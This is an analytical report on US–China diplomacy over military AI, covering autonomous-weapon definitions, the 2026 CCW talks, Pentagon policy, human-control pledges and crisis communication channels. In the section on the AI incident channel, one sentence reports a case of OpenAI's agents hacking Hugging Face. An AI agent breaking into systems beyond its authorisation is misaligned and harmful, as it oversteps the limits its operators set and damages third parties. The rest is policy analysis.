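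The A Coruña text affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and encouraged testing, training and clear chains of command. It also encouraged governments to share information about their oversight arrangements where national security allowed. Much of this resembles the Political Declaration, so the text's content alone probably doesn't explain why the United States declined to endorse it. Some attendees blamed the low number of endorsements on strained relations between Washington and its European allies.

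The American refusal to endorse a REAIM text cannot have caused China's, because China had already stopped endorsing these texts while the United States still backed them. But it deprived American diplomats of an argument they could make in 2024, that China had declined to endorse a text backed by 61 countries.

### The weapon China would ban

China prefers to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the CCW the "most appropriate forum" in October 2025. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014. All 128 parties must agree to a decision, so any one of them can block it.

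In 2018 China said at the Geneva talks that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. It listed five characteristics of such weapons, and in a 2022 working paper it used the same five to describe an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon.

A hypothetical drone shows how much that would forbid. An operator marks a 20-by-20-kilometre square on a map and launches the drone. It circles for up to an hour, compares its camera footage with stored images of air-defence vehicles, and dives on the first match without asking for human approval. The operator can call it back by radio. Its software does not change during the flight.

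| China's criterion | What it means | Does the drone meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | No, the operator sets the area and can recall it |
| No termination | Once it has started, nobody can stop it | No |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and injures whatever the conditions, setting or target | No, it looks for one type of vehicle |
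| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and gains abilities beyond what people expected | No |

The drone selects and attacks a target without human approval, which is what most governments mean by an autonomous weapon, but it meets only one of the ban's five criteria. If the enemy jams its radio, nobody can stop it, but it still searches for only one type of vehicle and doesn't learn. To fall under the ban, a weapon would have to be unstoppable, kill indiscriminately and develop abilities its designers had not planned. No sensible commander would order such a weapon, and the laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the PLA would give up almost nothing by accepting the ban.

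This reading assumes that a weapon must meet all five criteria. China's paper does not state this outright, but requiring only one would make little sense, because the ban would then cover every lethal weapon, including ordinary rifles.

The 2022 paper also describes "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which stay under human control and which people can suspend at any time. The jammed drone doesn't fit that description either, so it is neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable". China has not classified weapons that have lost contact with their operators, the case in which the PLA has most reason to want autonomy.

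China was not alone in defining autonomy so narrowly. British military doctrine of the time reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's broader intent, which no machine could then do. In 2018, China's futuristic definition might have reflected honest uncertainty about the technology, but it was harder to defend by 2022, when China repeated it.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

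From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts under a Dutch chair drafted "elements" of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held this view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a preparatory meeting at the United Nations (2026).

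The CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was to make the next decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol that year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted five more years of expert work towards a non-binding text.

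Russia objected to the agenda on the opening day. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other governments had to continue the talks informally to get around its veto. The proposal for a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how it shrank.

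| Stage | What the draft told the experts to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 am | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions, with its legal force left open |
| Saturday, by 3:30 am | Elaborate an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

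The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized "negotiations" of any kind. Diplomats announced a deal on 21 November, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Jurist reported that the experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, campaigners called it a "nothing burger", and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty" (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). It is a small advance on the old mandate, because the experts have moved from drafting elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself, but a single government can still stop them at every stage.

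Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes the United States and Russia weakening the text together. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), diplomats inside the talks told the *Guardian* that Russia was filibustering while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept. Both accounts may be true, because the Americans were looking for agreement on something non-binding. Russia refused so firmly that nobody found out whether the United States would have blocked a binding mandate by itself. Two EU diplomats told *Politico* that several American allies also resisted binding rules, namely Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel.

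### What China said in Geneva

According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a *Guardian* account, China was among the countries that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. The summary quotes no Chinese delegate and does not specify whether China expressed support or willingness. NPR, ABC News and Jurist do not mention China's position in their reports on the outcome.

China's earlier statements suggest that "willingness" is the safer word. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", but did not list the conditions. In a working paper submitted to the CCW the following month, China (2025) called stronger conventional arms control "an urgent task". In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend (Fudan University's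 *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026)).

If China did back a protocol in November, it went further than the United States, at least in public. Doing so would have carried little risk, because Russia was already blocking negotiations, the United States opposed a binding result, and China could still insist on its five criteria if talks began. China could gain favor with the majority without the PLA changing anything. The experts' sessions in 2027 will be a better test, because China will have to say whether it accepts a definition that covers weapons like the hypothetical drone.

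The United States can claim little credit for China's position. It had argued against binding rules, so any Chinese move towards them was a move away from American policy. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military AI came in the same week, and Bot Mutiny reports that American delegates mentioned the discussion between Trump and Xi but were still reluctant to accept a treaty.

### The American case for voluntary rules

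The United States set out its reasons for preferring voluntary rules to a treaty in a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards (2026) summarises in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. It argues that governments can adopt and update voluntary rules faster than treaties as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it would apply only to countries that ratified it. It also argues that nobody has shown that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or cause excessive injury, and that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians.

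The last of these arguments has some force. A missile that recognises a hospital and turns away is better than one that flies to fixed coordinates regardless of what is there. But this is an argument against a total ban, and many treaty supporters want to regulate most autonomous weapons and prohibit only some. UN human rights chief Volker Türk, for example, would prohibit weapons that target people and systems whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

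The argument about separate regimes is weaker. The Political Declaration also applies only to the countries that join it, and China has not. Speed is an advantage, but a government that can adopt a rule quickly can also drop it quickly.

The United States also maintains that no new treaty is necessary. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it said that existing humanitarian law provides the framework for autonomous weapons and that states should spell out how that law applies. It had already proposed draft articles to do this with several other countries. Under existing law, a commander who launches a drone at a crowded market acts illegally whether or not software chose the exact target.

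Supporters of a treaty answer that the law was written for people making judgements, and that it becomes unclear who is responsible when an officer approves a search area and a machine does the rest. China's alternative is also a problem for Washington's critics, because a ban on the weapon as China defines it would add almost nothing to existing law. Both armed forces could therefore be left equally free even if China accepted a treaty and the United States rejected it.

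In 2023 the State Department also justified delay by telling Breaking Defense that governments still had "basic disagreements" about which weapons they were discussing. The experts' consensus on draft elements has weakened that objection, but China's criteria suggest that it had some basis.

### What binds the Pentagon

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons dates from January 2023 and does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define those levels, and American officials have long said that they depend on the weapon and the situation. Operators of a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles have almost no time for judgement, while those using a drone to hunt vehicles near a town have more.

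Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before units receive them. Some systems are exempt, including human-supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

These rules bind Pentagon staff, but a later secretary can rewrite them. Congress has required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, so it would probably become known if the rules were loosened.

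The wider policy on military AI now prioritizes speed. In a January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" force and to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. The new Autonomous Warfare Command fits that priority. Bot Mutiny cites investigative reports that the American military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If 50 officers shared that work equally, each would have three minutes per decision, which could be enough to check a parked missile launcher but hardly enough to find out who is inside a house.

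The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty suggests that the United States can sometimes promote standards that it declines to make binding. Neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty, yet neither has openly carried out a nuclear test since signing it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also has an advantage over many treaties, because Chinese officers can read it and see which officials must approve a weapon.

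How much American commitment to a rule matters to China probably depends on how much military advantage China would give up by following it. The PLA gains from testing its software under realistic conditions whether or not the United States has signed anything, so American reluctance matters little for rules on testing. But a rule that stops a weapon from attacking after it loses contact could lose a battle for the side that obeys it, so a Chinese general would want to know that the United States could not abandon it by changing a directive. The United States offers no such assurance, and its refusal to endorse the A Coruña text makes even its voluntary commitments look less durable.

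### A weapon both countries gave up

In October 1995 the members of the CCW adopted a protocol against blinding lasers. It forbids armed forces to use lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and forbids states to transfer them to anyone. China joined in 1998 and the United States in 2009.

The United States and China both had laser weapons programmes to give up. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could find and disable enemy optical sights and could also damage the eyes of soldiers looking through them. The Chinese arms maker NORINCO was advertising the ZM-87, a portable laser that could injure soldiers' eyes two to three kilometres away. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned for years for a ban, which the United States resisted. In September 1995 the Pentagon changed its position and renounced lasers designed to blind permanently,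 and the next month it cancelled the army's project. China reportedly stopped producing the ZM-87 a few years later.

The United States gave up the weapon weeks before the protocol, and China accepted the same limit, so the American example may have influenced China. But the campaign against the weapon had begun elsewhere, and no Chinese account credits the Pentagon's decision. The United States probably helped most by no longer obstructing the protocol. It used no threats or payments, and China's commitment has lasted 28 years.

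The ban on blinding lasers also required armies to give up little. The weapons were new and had never decided a battle, and each army could imagine its own soldiers being blinded. The protocol has no inspections and does not prohibit building the weapons. It lets armed forces keep lasers that measure distance or disable sensors, even if these sometimes blind people by accident. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a military-grade laser. China denied it, and the ban does not cover temporary blindness.

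Türk's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people has a similar form, because it defines the banned weapon by its purpose. But armies would be giving up far more, since drones that hunt infantry are much more useful than blinding lasers ever were. The United States and China would both have to give up these drones before learning how much they needed them. Breaches would also be harder to prove. A doctor can examine a soldier's retinas for burns, but a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person or a program chose its target.

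## The pledges on human control, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese presidents have also discussed human control directly. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping issued a statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024. Two years later, according to Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi reached a wider understanding on military AI. Of the two governments' promises, these are the closest to what the American proposals ask for.

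The United States and China had already agreed to some of this in 2019, when they and 96 other countries adopted non-binding guidelines in Geneva, according to Lau's *China, US see the risks AI systems can bring*. Under the guidelines, humans must remain responsible for using autonomous weapons, and armed forces should test the weapons fully before deploying them. A later pledge adds something only if it is more specific than the guidelines or armed forces follow it more closely.

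### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi discussed military AI at their summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. According to Lau, they agreed to work together on regulating it but gave no specifics. Over the next year, the two militaries resumed high-level contacts, each government co-sponsored the other's AI resolution at the United Nations, and officials held the AI talks in Geneva that Beall later dismissed. But China suspended the nuclear arms control consultations in July 2024, and in September it declined to endorse the REAIM blueprint in Seoul.

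Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's official summary echoed the nuclear point, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

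Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the American aim to reporters that evening (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He was worried about the longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything", though he did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He saw a simple principle as a place to start and hoped that work on reducing nuclear risks would follow. He distinguished this from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it puts them.

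China's aims are harder to establish. Xi complained about American chip controls in his opening remarks, but Biden defended them, so Xi got no relief on the issue he raised most openly. Xi also said China was ready to work with the incoming Trump administration for a "smooth transition". A friendly statement with the departing president may have served that purpose.

### Why China agreed after declining in Seoul

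A reporter asked Sullivan how Beijing's position had changed since Seoul. He said he could not speak for Chinese decision-making, only that the two sides now had an agreement they did not have at Woodside. Beijing has not explained the change in detail either, so its reasons have to be inferred.

The Lima statement's narrower wording probably made it easier for China to accept than the Seoul blueprint. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China could agree to it and still use AI to search radar data for incoming missiles.

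Xi may also have preferred the setting. In Lima he made a statement as the American president's equal, at a meeting he hosted in his own hotel, whereas in Seoul China would have been one of 62 governments endorsing a text that others had drafted. Stokes and Remler's explanation, a year of grinding diplomacy, is compatible with both of these accounts, because negotiators who spend a year on one sentence can find out which words the other side will accept.

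China may also have agreed because the promise would commit it to very little if Biden's successor never asked about it. Biden had two months left in office, and Sullivan admitted that he had no assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward.

### A human decision based on a machine's warning

A nuclear launch involves several steps, and the Lima statement names one of them.

| Step | What AI could do | Lima statement | Seoul blueprint |
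|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Judge from satellite and radar data whether missiles are coming | Not covered | Covered ("informing") |
| Advice | Rank the possible responses for the leader | Not covered | Covered ("informing") |
| Decision | Choose whether to launch | Covered | Covered |
| Execution | Assign targets and pass orders to launch crews | Unclear | Covered ("executing") |

A leader with full control over the decision to launch nuclear weapons may still make it on false information if the warning is wrong. Suppose warning software checks the sensor data once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in a million checks. With about 526,000 minutes in a year, it would raise a false alarm roughly every two years. Every such alarm to date would have been false, because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another. But a leader who hears one has only minutes to decide,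 and the software will have been right every minute since the last alarm.

The problem grows as China develops the ability to launch on warning, because only a force that waits until after an attack can safely doubt its sensors.

The statement also does not define "human control". It does not specify how many people must agree, what they should see besides the machine's conclusion, or whether a leader could authorise a response in advance and leave the timing to software. The sentence on military AI in general is even vaguer, because any government would call its own programmes prudent and responsible.

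### Three summits in 2026

Before Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments were considering regular talks on AI risks, including autonomous military systems, with Bessent leading the American side, according to the Daily Signal, a conservative American news site that cited the *Wall Street Journal*. *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026) cites Chinese analysts who thought the presidents might discuss the 2024 understanding in more detail but expected more attention to communication channels. The United States was then at war with Iran and using AI more extensively than in any earlier conflict. One of the systems it used, Palantir's Maven, recommended possible operations.

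The Beijing summit produced no signed commitment on AI, as Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) noted before the next summit. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), however, credits the meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI, and DigiChina counts the start of institution-building among the summit's less noticed achievements.

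By September the two presidents seemed to disagree about controls on AI. On the morning of their Washington summit, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department, according to an Associated Press report carried by Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Later that day Xi urged that AI stay under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). At the end of the summit, the two sides agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on further talks in November.

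The White House also said the presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese official texts have not adopted the new term. In Yang and Wang's Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen summit, Xi talks about artificial intelligence, and "super intelligence" appears only where the reporters summarise Trump.

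Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, says they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. It is unclear whether he meant a definition of superintelligence or of the guardrails, but nobody has published either. During the same visit he warned other Pacific leaders against regulation that would "stifle" the industry, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

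The presidents also met Vladimir Putin that day, and the three declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The meeting was an obvious chance to bring Russia into the 2024 pledge, as Sun and several American analysts had suggested. The Korea Times' summary of the declaration lists a dialogue on nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and legal immunity for officials, but nothing on human control. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

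### What Bessent and Xinhua reported

Bessent described the understanding on military AI the next day in an interview with CNBC. AsiaOne quotes him describing what it covers in three different ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and in the same sentence that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

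The word "major" makes the rule much narrower. If an uncrewed patrol boat mistook a fishing vessel for a raider and fired without human approval, that would break a rule about any military decision, but probably not a rule about major operations, because it fired only one shot at one boat. If an admiral ordered 500 drones to attack a port and software picked every target, the admiral would still have kept to the narrower rule, because a human launched the operation.

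The broader rule would be awkward for the United States, because the guns that defend its ships against incoming missiles would comply only if a person watching them counts as being involved. Bessent probably meant something closer to the narrower rule, which hardly any armed force would want to break. China's proposed ban is similar, since it covers weapons that nobody would order.

Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries "should" strengthen coordination against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It does not present this as something Xi and Trump agreed, but uses the word "agreed" for an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Yang and Wang report that Trump mentioned super intelligence only as a field for more cooperation, alongside farm products and energy.

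| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Shenzhen, according to Xinhua |
|---|---|---|---|
| What humans should control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions, or major military operations | AI in general |
| Who supports it | Both presidents | Both presidents | Xi, as a proposal |
| Did the other government publish it? | Yes | No | Not in these words |

The two accounts of Shenzhen do not contradict each other. If all AI must stay under human control, so must military AI, and Xi may have said more than Xinhua printed. But China published the point about nuclear weapons in 2024, when it had accepted a specific sentence, so its silence on military operations this time suggests that the presidents did not agree on a text. Warren Christopher and Qian Qichen also described their 1994 missile statement differently.

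Beijing does not appear to have confirmed the military part since the summit, at least in English, and there is no sign of a joint text.

### How much of this was American influence

The timing of the 2024 pledge is reasonably consistent with American influence. China had supported human control of weapons in general since at least 2019, but it had never before said this about nuclear weapons, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). The pledge followed a year of American requests, and its wording resembles part of the nuclear clause that Washington put into the Political Declaration in February 2023 and later removed.

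American officials most likely persuaded their Chinese counterparts, with recognition from an American president as a modest reward. Threats or material rewards are less likely explanations, because Washington made no concessions on chips. This evidence is circumstantial, and no Chinese official has explained the decision in public. A draft showing who proposed which words would be far more useful.

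China would almost certainly have kept humans in charge of its nuclear weapons without American diplomacy, because the Party insists on political control. American diplomacy therefore deserves credit for the public promise and probably for its timing, but not for the practice the promise describes. On the ladder of depth, the promise has reached the level of public words. Neither government has disowned it in two years, though nothing has tested it.

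The case for American influence is much weaker for Shenzhen. Xi had used the phrase "under human control" in Washington two months earlier, when Trump publicly opposed guardrails. Between September and November, Trump's public position changed more than Xi's. If one president influenced the other, Xi may have influenced Trump, although Bessent's talks with Chinese officials could have moved both. The military wording might still be an American achievement, but only if China accepts it in public.

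### What the promises cost

Neither government seems to have given up anything it was planning to do. Sullivan effectively said so when he remarked that no one was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Bessent likewise said that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition". American use of AI in Iran would also comply with the understanding, as long as an officer approved the operations that Maven recommended.

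The clearest potential drawback of the nuclear promise for a government is that it rules out a system that retaliates automatically if the country's leaders are killed. A country that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might want such a system, especially if it has a small arsenal and a single leader who makes all the important decisions, as China long had. If Beijing took the Lima statement seriously, it would need another way to ensure retaliation, such as giving launch authority to a second group of people, and the Party might dislike that even more.

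Keeping humans in control could also become harder in a war over Taiwan. Officers on both sides would be under pressure to let drones that had lost contact with their operators choose targets themselves. The broad version of the Shenzhen understanding would forbid this, but the version about launching major operations would not. Because China has stayed silent and Bessent has changed his wording, both armed forces are free to choose the less restrictive version.

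### Signs that a promise has reached the armed forces

The next chance to agree on a common text is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne's preview covers tariffs and the trade truce. A useful text would appear in both English and Chinese, mention armed forces, and explain what counts as a major operation.

Orders would be better evidence than another statement. The Pentagon could revise its directive on autonomous weapons to refer to the understanding, and would have to report the change to Congress. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that the systems they field are robust, steerable and controllable (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The memorandum covers a related subject, but it cannot be a result of the Shenzhen meeting, because he signed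 it five months earlier.

In China, the equivalent would be a Central Military Commission regulation that lists which decisions software may not make and who is accountable for them. Outsiders might learn of it from *PLA Daily* or from later disciplinary cases. Another article saying that humans command machines would prove little, because the newspaper regularly printed such articles long before the Shenzhen meeting.

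Training exercises would show whether human review prevents mistakes. Suppose officers review 200 targets recommended by software, and the organisers have secretly made 20 of them wrong. If the officers approve 19 of those 20, a human was involved in every decision but prevented only one mistake, whereas catching 15 would show that their review is useful. Nuclear warning crews could practise with false alarms in the same way. Neither government would want to publish its scores, but each could tell the other that it runs such exercises and describe the method.

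The most durable evidence of human control would be in the design of the systems. A launch network could require a physical action by two people, who see the raw radar and satellite data as well as the software's assessment. A drone could be built to hold fire by default when it loses contact. Chinese tenders might reveal such a requirement for drones. For nuclear command, outsiders would probably have to rely on what Chinese officers chose to tell them.

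## Crisis lines between the two militaries, and the AI incident channel

In past crises, Chinese officers have often told their American counterparts nothing. Since 1998 the two militaries have signed several agreements on how to communicate and how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. These agreements have worked best when relations were already good. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, which could fail in the same way.

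### An agreement to hold meetings

In January 1998 the two defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It committed them to regular talks about safety at sea, but did not set rules for encounters or create an emergency telephone line.

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers, but they did not take his calls. A Chinese diplomat finally met him about 12 hours after the collision. The two sides did not use the maritime agreement until months later, when they held a special meeting in Guam to discuss the collision.

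The officers probably had no authority to say anything until the leadership had settled its position, a problem that a better phone line would not have solved. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct line in 2008, but they generally arrange calls on it in advance, so it suits a planned conversation better than an emergency.

### Rules that pilots could ignore

In April 2014 China, the United States and 19 other countries adopted a code for unplanned encounters at sea. It gives ships standard signals and advises captains not to point guns, missiles or fire-control radar at each other. That November the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on rules for encounters between their ships, and in September 2015 they added rules for aircraft. Neither the code nor the rules are binding.

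The available figures do not suggest that the rules restrained Chinese pilots for long. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the decade before. That is about 90 a year, compared with fewer than 18 a year in the earlier period. But the rules for aircraft were in place for roughly six years of that decade, so the figures cannot show whether they helped at first. The counts also depend on American judgements of what is risky.

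The Pentagon later reported that such intercepts fell markedly after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The rules had not changed, so the most likely explanation is that Chinese commanders received different instructions. If so, Beijing can make its pilots fly more safely when it wants to, and written rules mainly give the pilots a standard to follow once Beijing has decided that they should.

### Silence as a protest

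In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded with large military exercises around the island and cancelled talks between regional commanders, annual defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings. It cut these contacts when its forces were becoming more active and an accident was becoming more likely.

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China again declined. Its defence ministry later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a call. That June, a Chinese destroyer cut across the path of an American one in the Taiwan Strait at a distance of about 140 metres. China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, was at the same conference in Singapore as Austin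 that weekend but would not hold formal talks with him.

Biden and Xi agreed to restore the contacts in November 2023. The countries' top officers spoke the next month, maritime safety talks resumed in April 2024, and regional commanders spoke that September. The maritime talks have been fairly durable. They continued after China suspended nuclear consultations in July 2024, and officers met in Shanghai in April 2025 as a tariff war began.

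Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that the maritime agreement shows such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. That is a fair account of how the maritime talks survive ordinary quarrels, but they broke down in 2022 over a serious dispute about Taiwan.

### Insurance or a seat belt for a speeding driver

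American officials see a hotline as insurance. Accidents will happen wherever rival forces operate close together, and a prompt explanation may stop one from leading to war.

Many people in Beijing think the accidents happen because American forces patrol so close to China. They think a hotline would encourage more patrols by making them safer. American officials have heard Chinese counterparts compare a hotline to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. In Singapore, Li said that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

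China's silence has some logic, because China cannot easily stop American patrols and the fear of a collision is one of its few ways to discourage them. But there is little evidence that silence reduces the patrols. American surveillance planes flew near China for decades before the two countries had a hotline, and kept flying there after Beijing cut contacts in 2022. A Beijing research group that tracks these flights counted roughly 1,000 over the South China Sea in 2022 and about as many in 2023.

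Some Chinese experts also favour more contact. In *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, Zhou, a retired PLA officer, points out that Washington and Moscow kept up professional communication despite their hostility, and recommends the same for AI, cyber operations and space. Zhou was encouraged that a new working group of defence officials discussed "crisis" rather than "accidents" at its first meeting in October 2020. Less than two years later, China cancelled the three sets of contacts.

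The seat-belt objection is weaker for AI because a Chinese system could malfunction as easily as an American one, and could do so far from any patrol. Beijing might therefore need to send warnings as often as it received them.

### What the two governments agreed in September 2026

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. Six days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments published the result.

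China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House used almost the same words. These matching statements are much better evidence of agreement than Bessent's account of Shenzhen, which China has not confirmed. They are also decent evidence of American influence, because Washington made the proposal and Beijing accepted it within a week. But accepting required little of China, and an agreement to report accidents does not commit either country to preventing them.

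The ministry also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It does not link the memorandum to AI, or the AI channel to the armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two presidents.

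Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said publicly which incidents would justify a message or what it should contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. They have not published a response time either.

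It is also unclear whether the channel covers military systems. Lonergan's phrase "national security incidents" suggests that it might, and OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026) listed crises caused by autonomous military systems among the topics under consideration in May. There are more signs that it does not:

- According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place in September as part of the trade talks. Trade officials do not command drones.
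- Bessent's own examples of the risks were runaway AI agents and non-state actors, including in cyberspace, as now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reported. He also discussed a case in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- Tsinghua CISS, the centre that has long held talks with Brookings, would start with misuse by non-state actors, particularly cyberattacks and biological threats.
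- The White House calls it a channel for "SI incidents", and a drone with simple navigation software might not count as super intelligence.

### Did the November exchange happen?

Neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue scheduled for November took place. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But AsiaOne's and Xinhua's reports on the Shenzhen summit do not mention a session, the channel or the military memorandum. On 24 November, five days after the summit, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November.

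Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, since Bessent was there with the president, but they have not published any test methods, contact points or definition of an incident. There is also no public evidence that the militaries have signed their memorandum.

Abiri's criticism is that reporting an incident helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The same argument applies to weapons, because reporting a stray drone is a poor substitute for testing it properly beforehand.

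### Why Lonergan does not call this arms control

Lonergan argues that the September arrangements should be judged as confidence-building measures, which aim to prevent accidental escalation, rather than as arms control. They do not slow either country's work on AI, change the balance of power, or provide for enforcement and verification. Judged as a confidence-building measure, the channel would succeed if officials used it quickly and honestly, even if neither country gave up any weapons.

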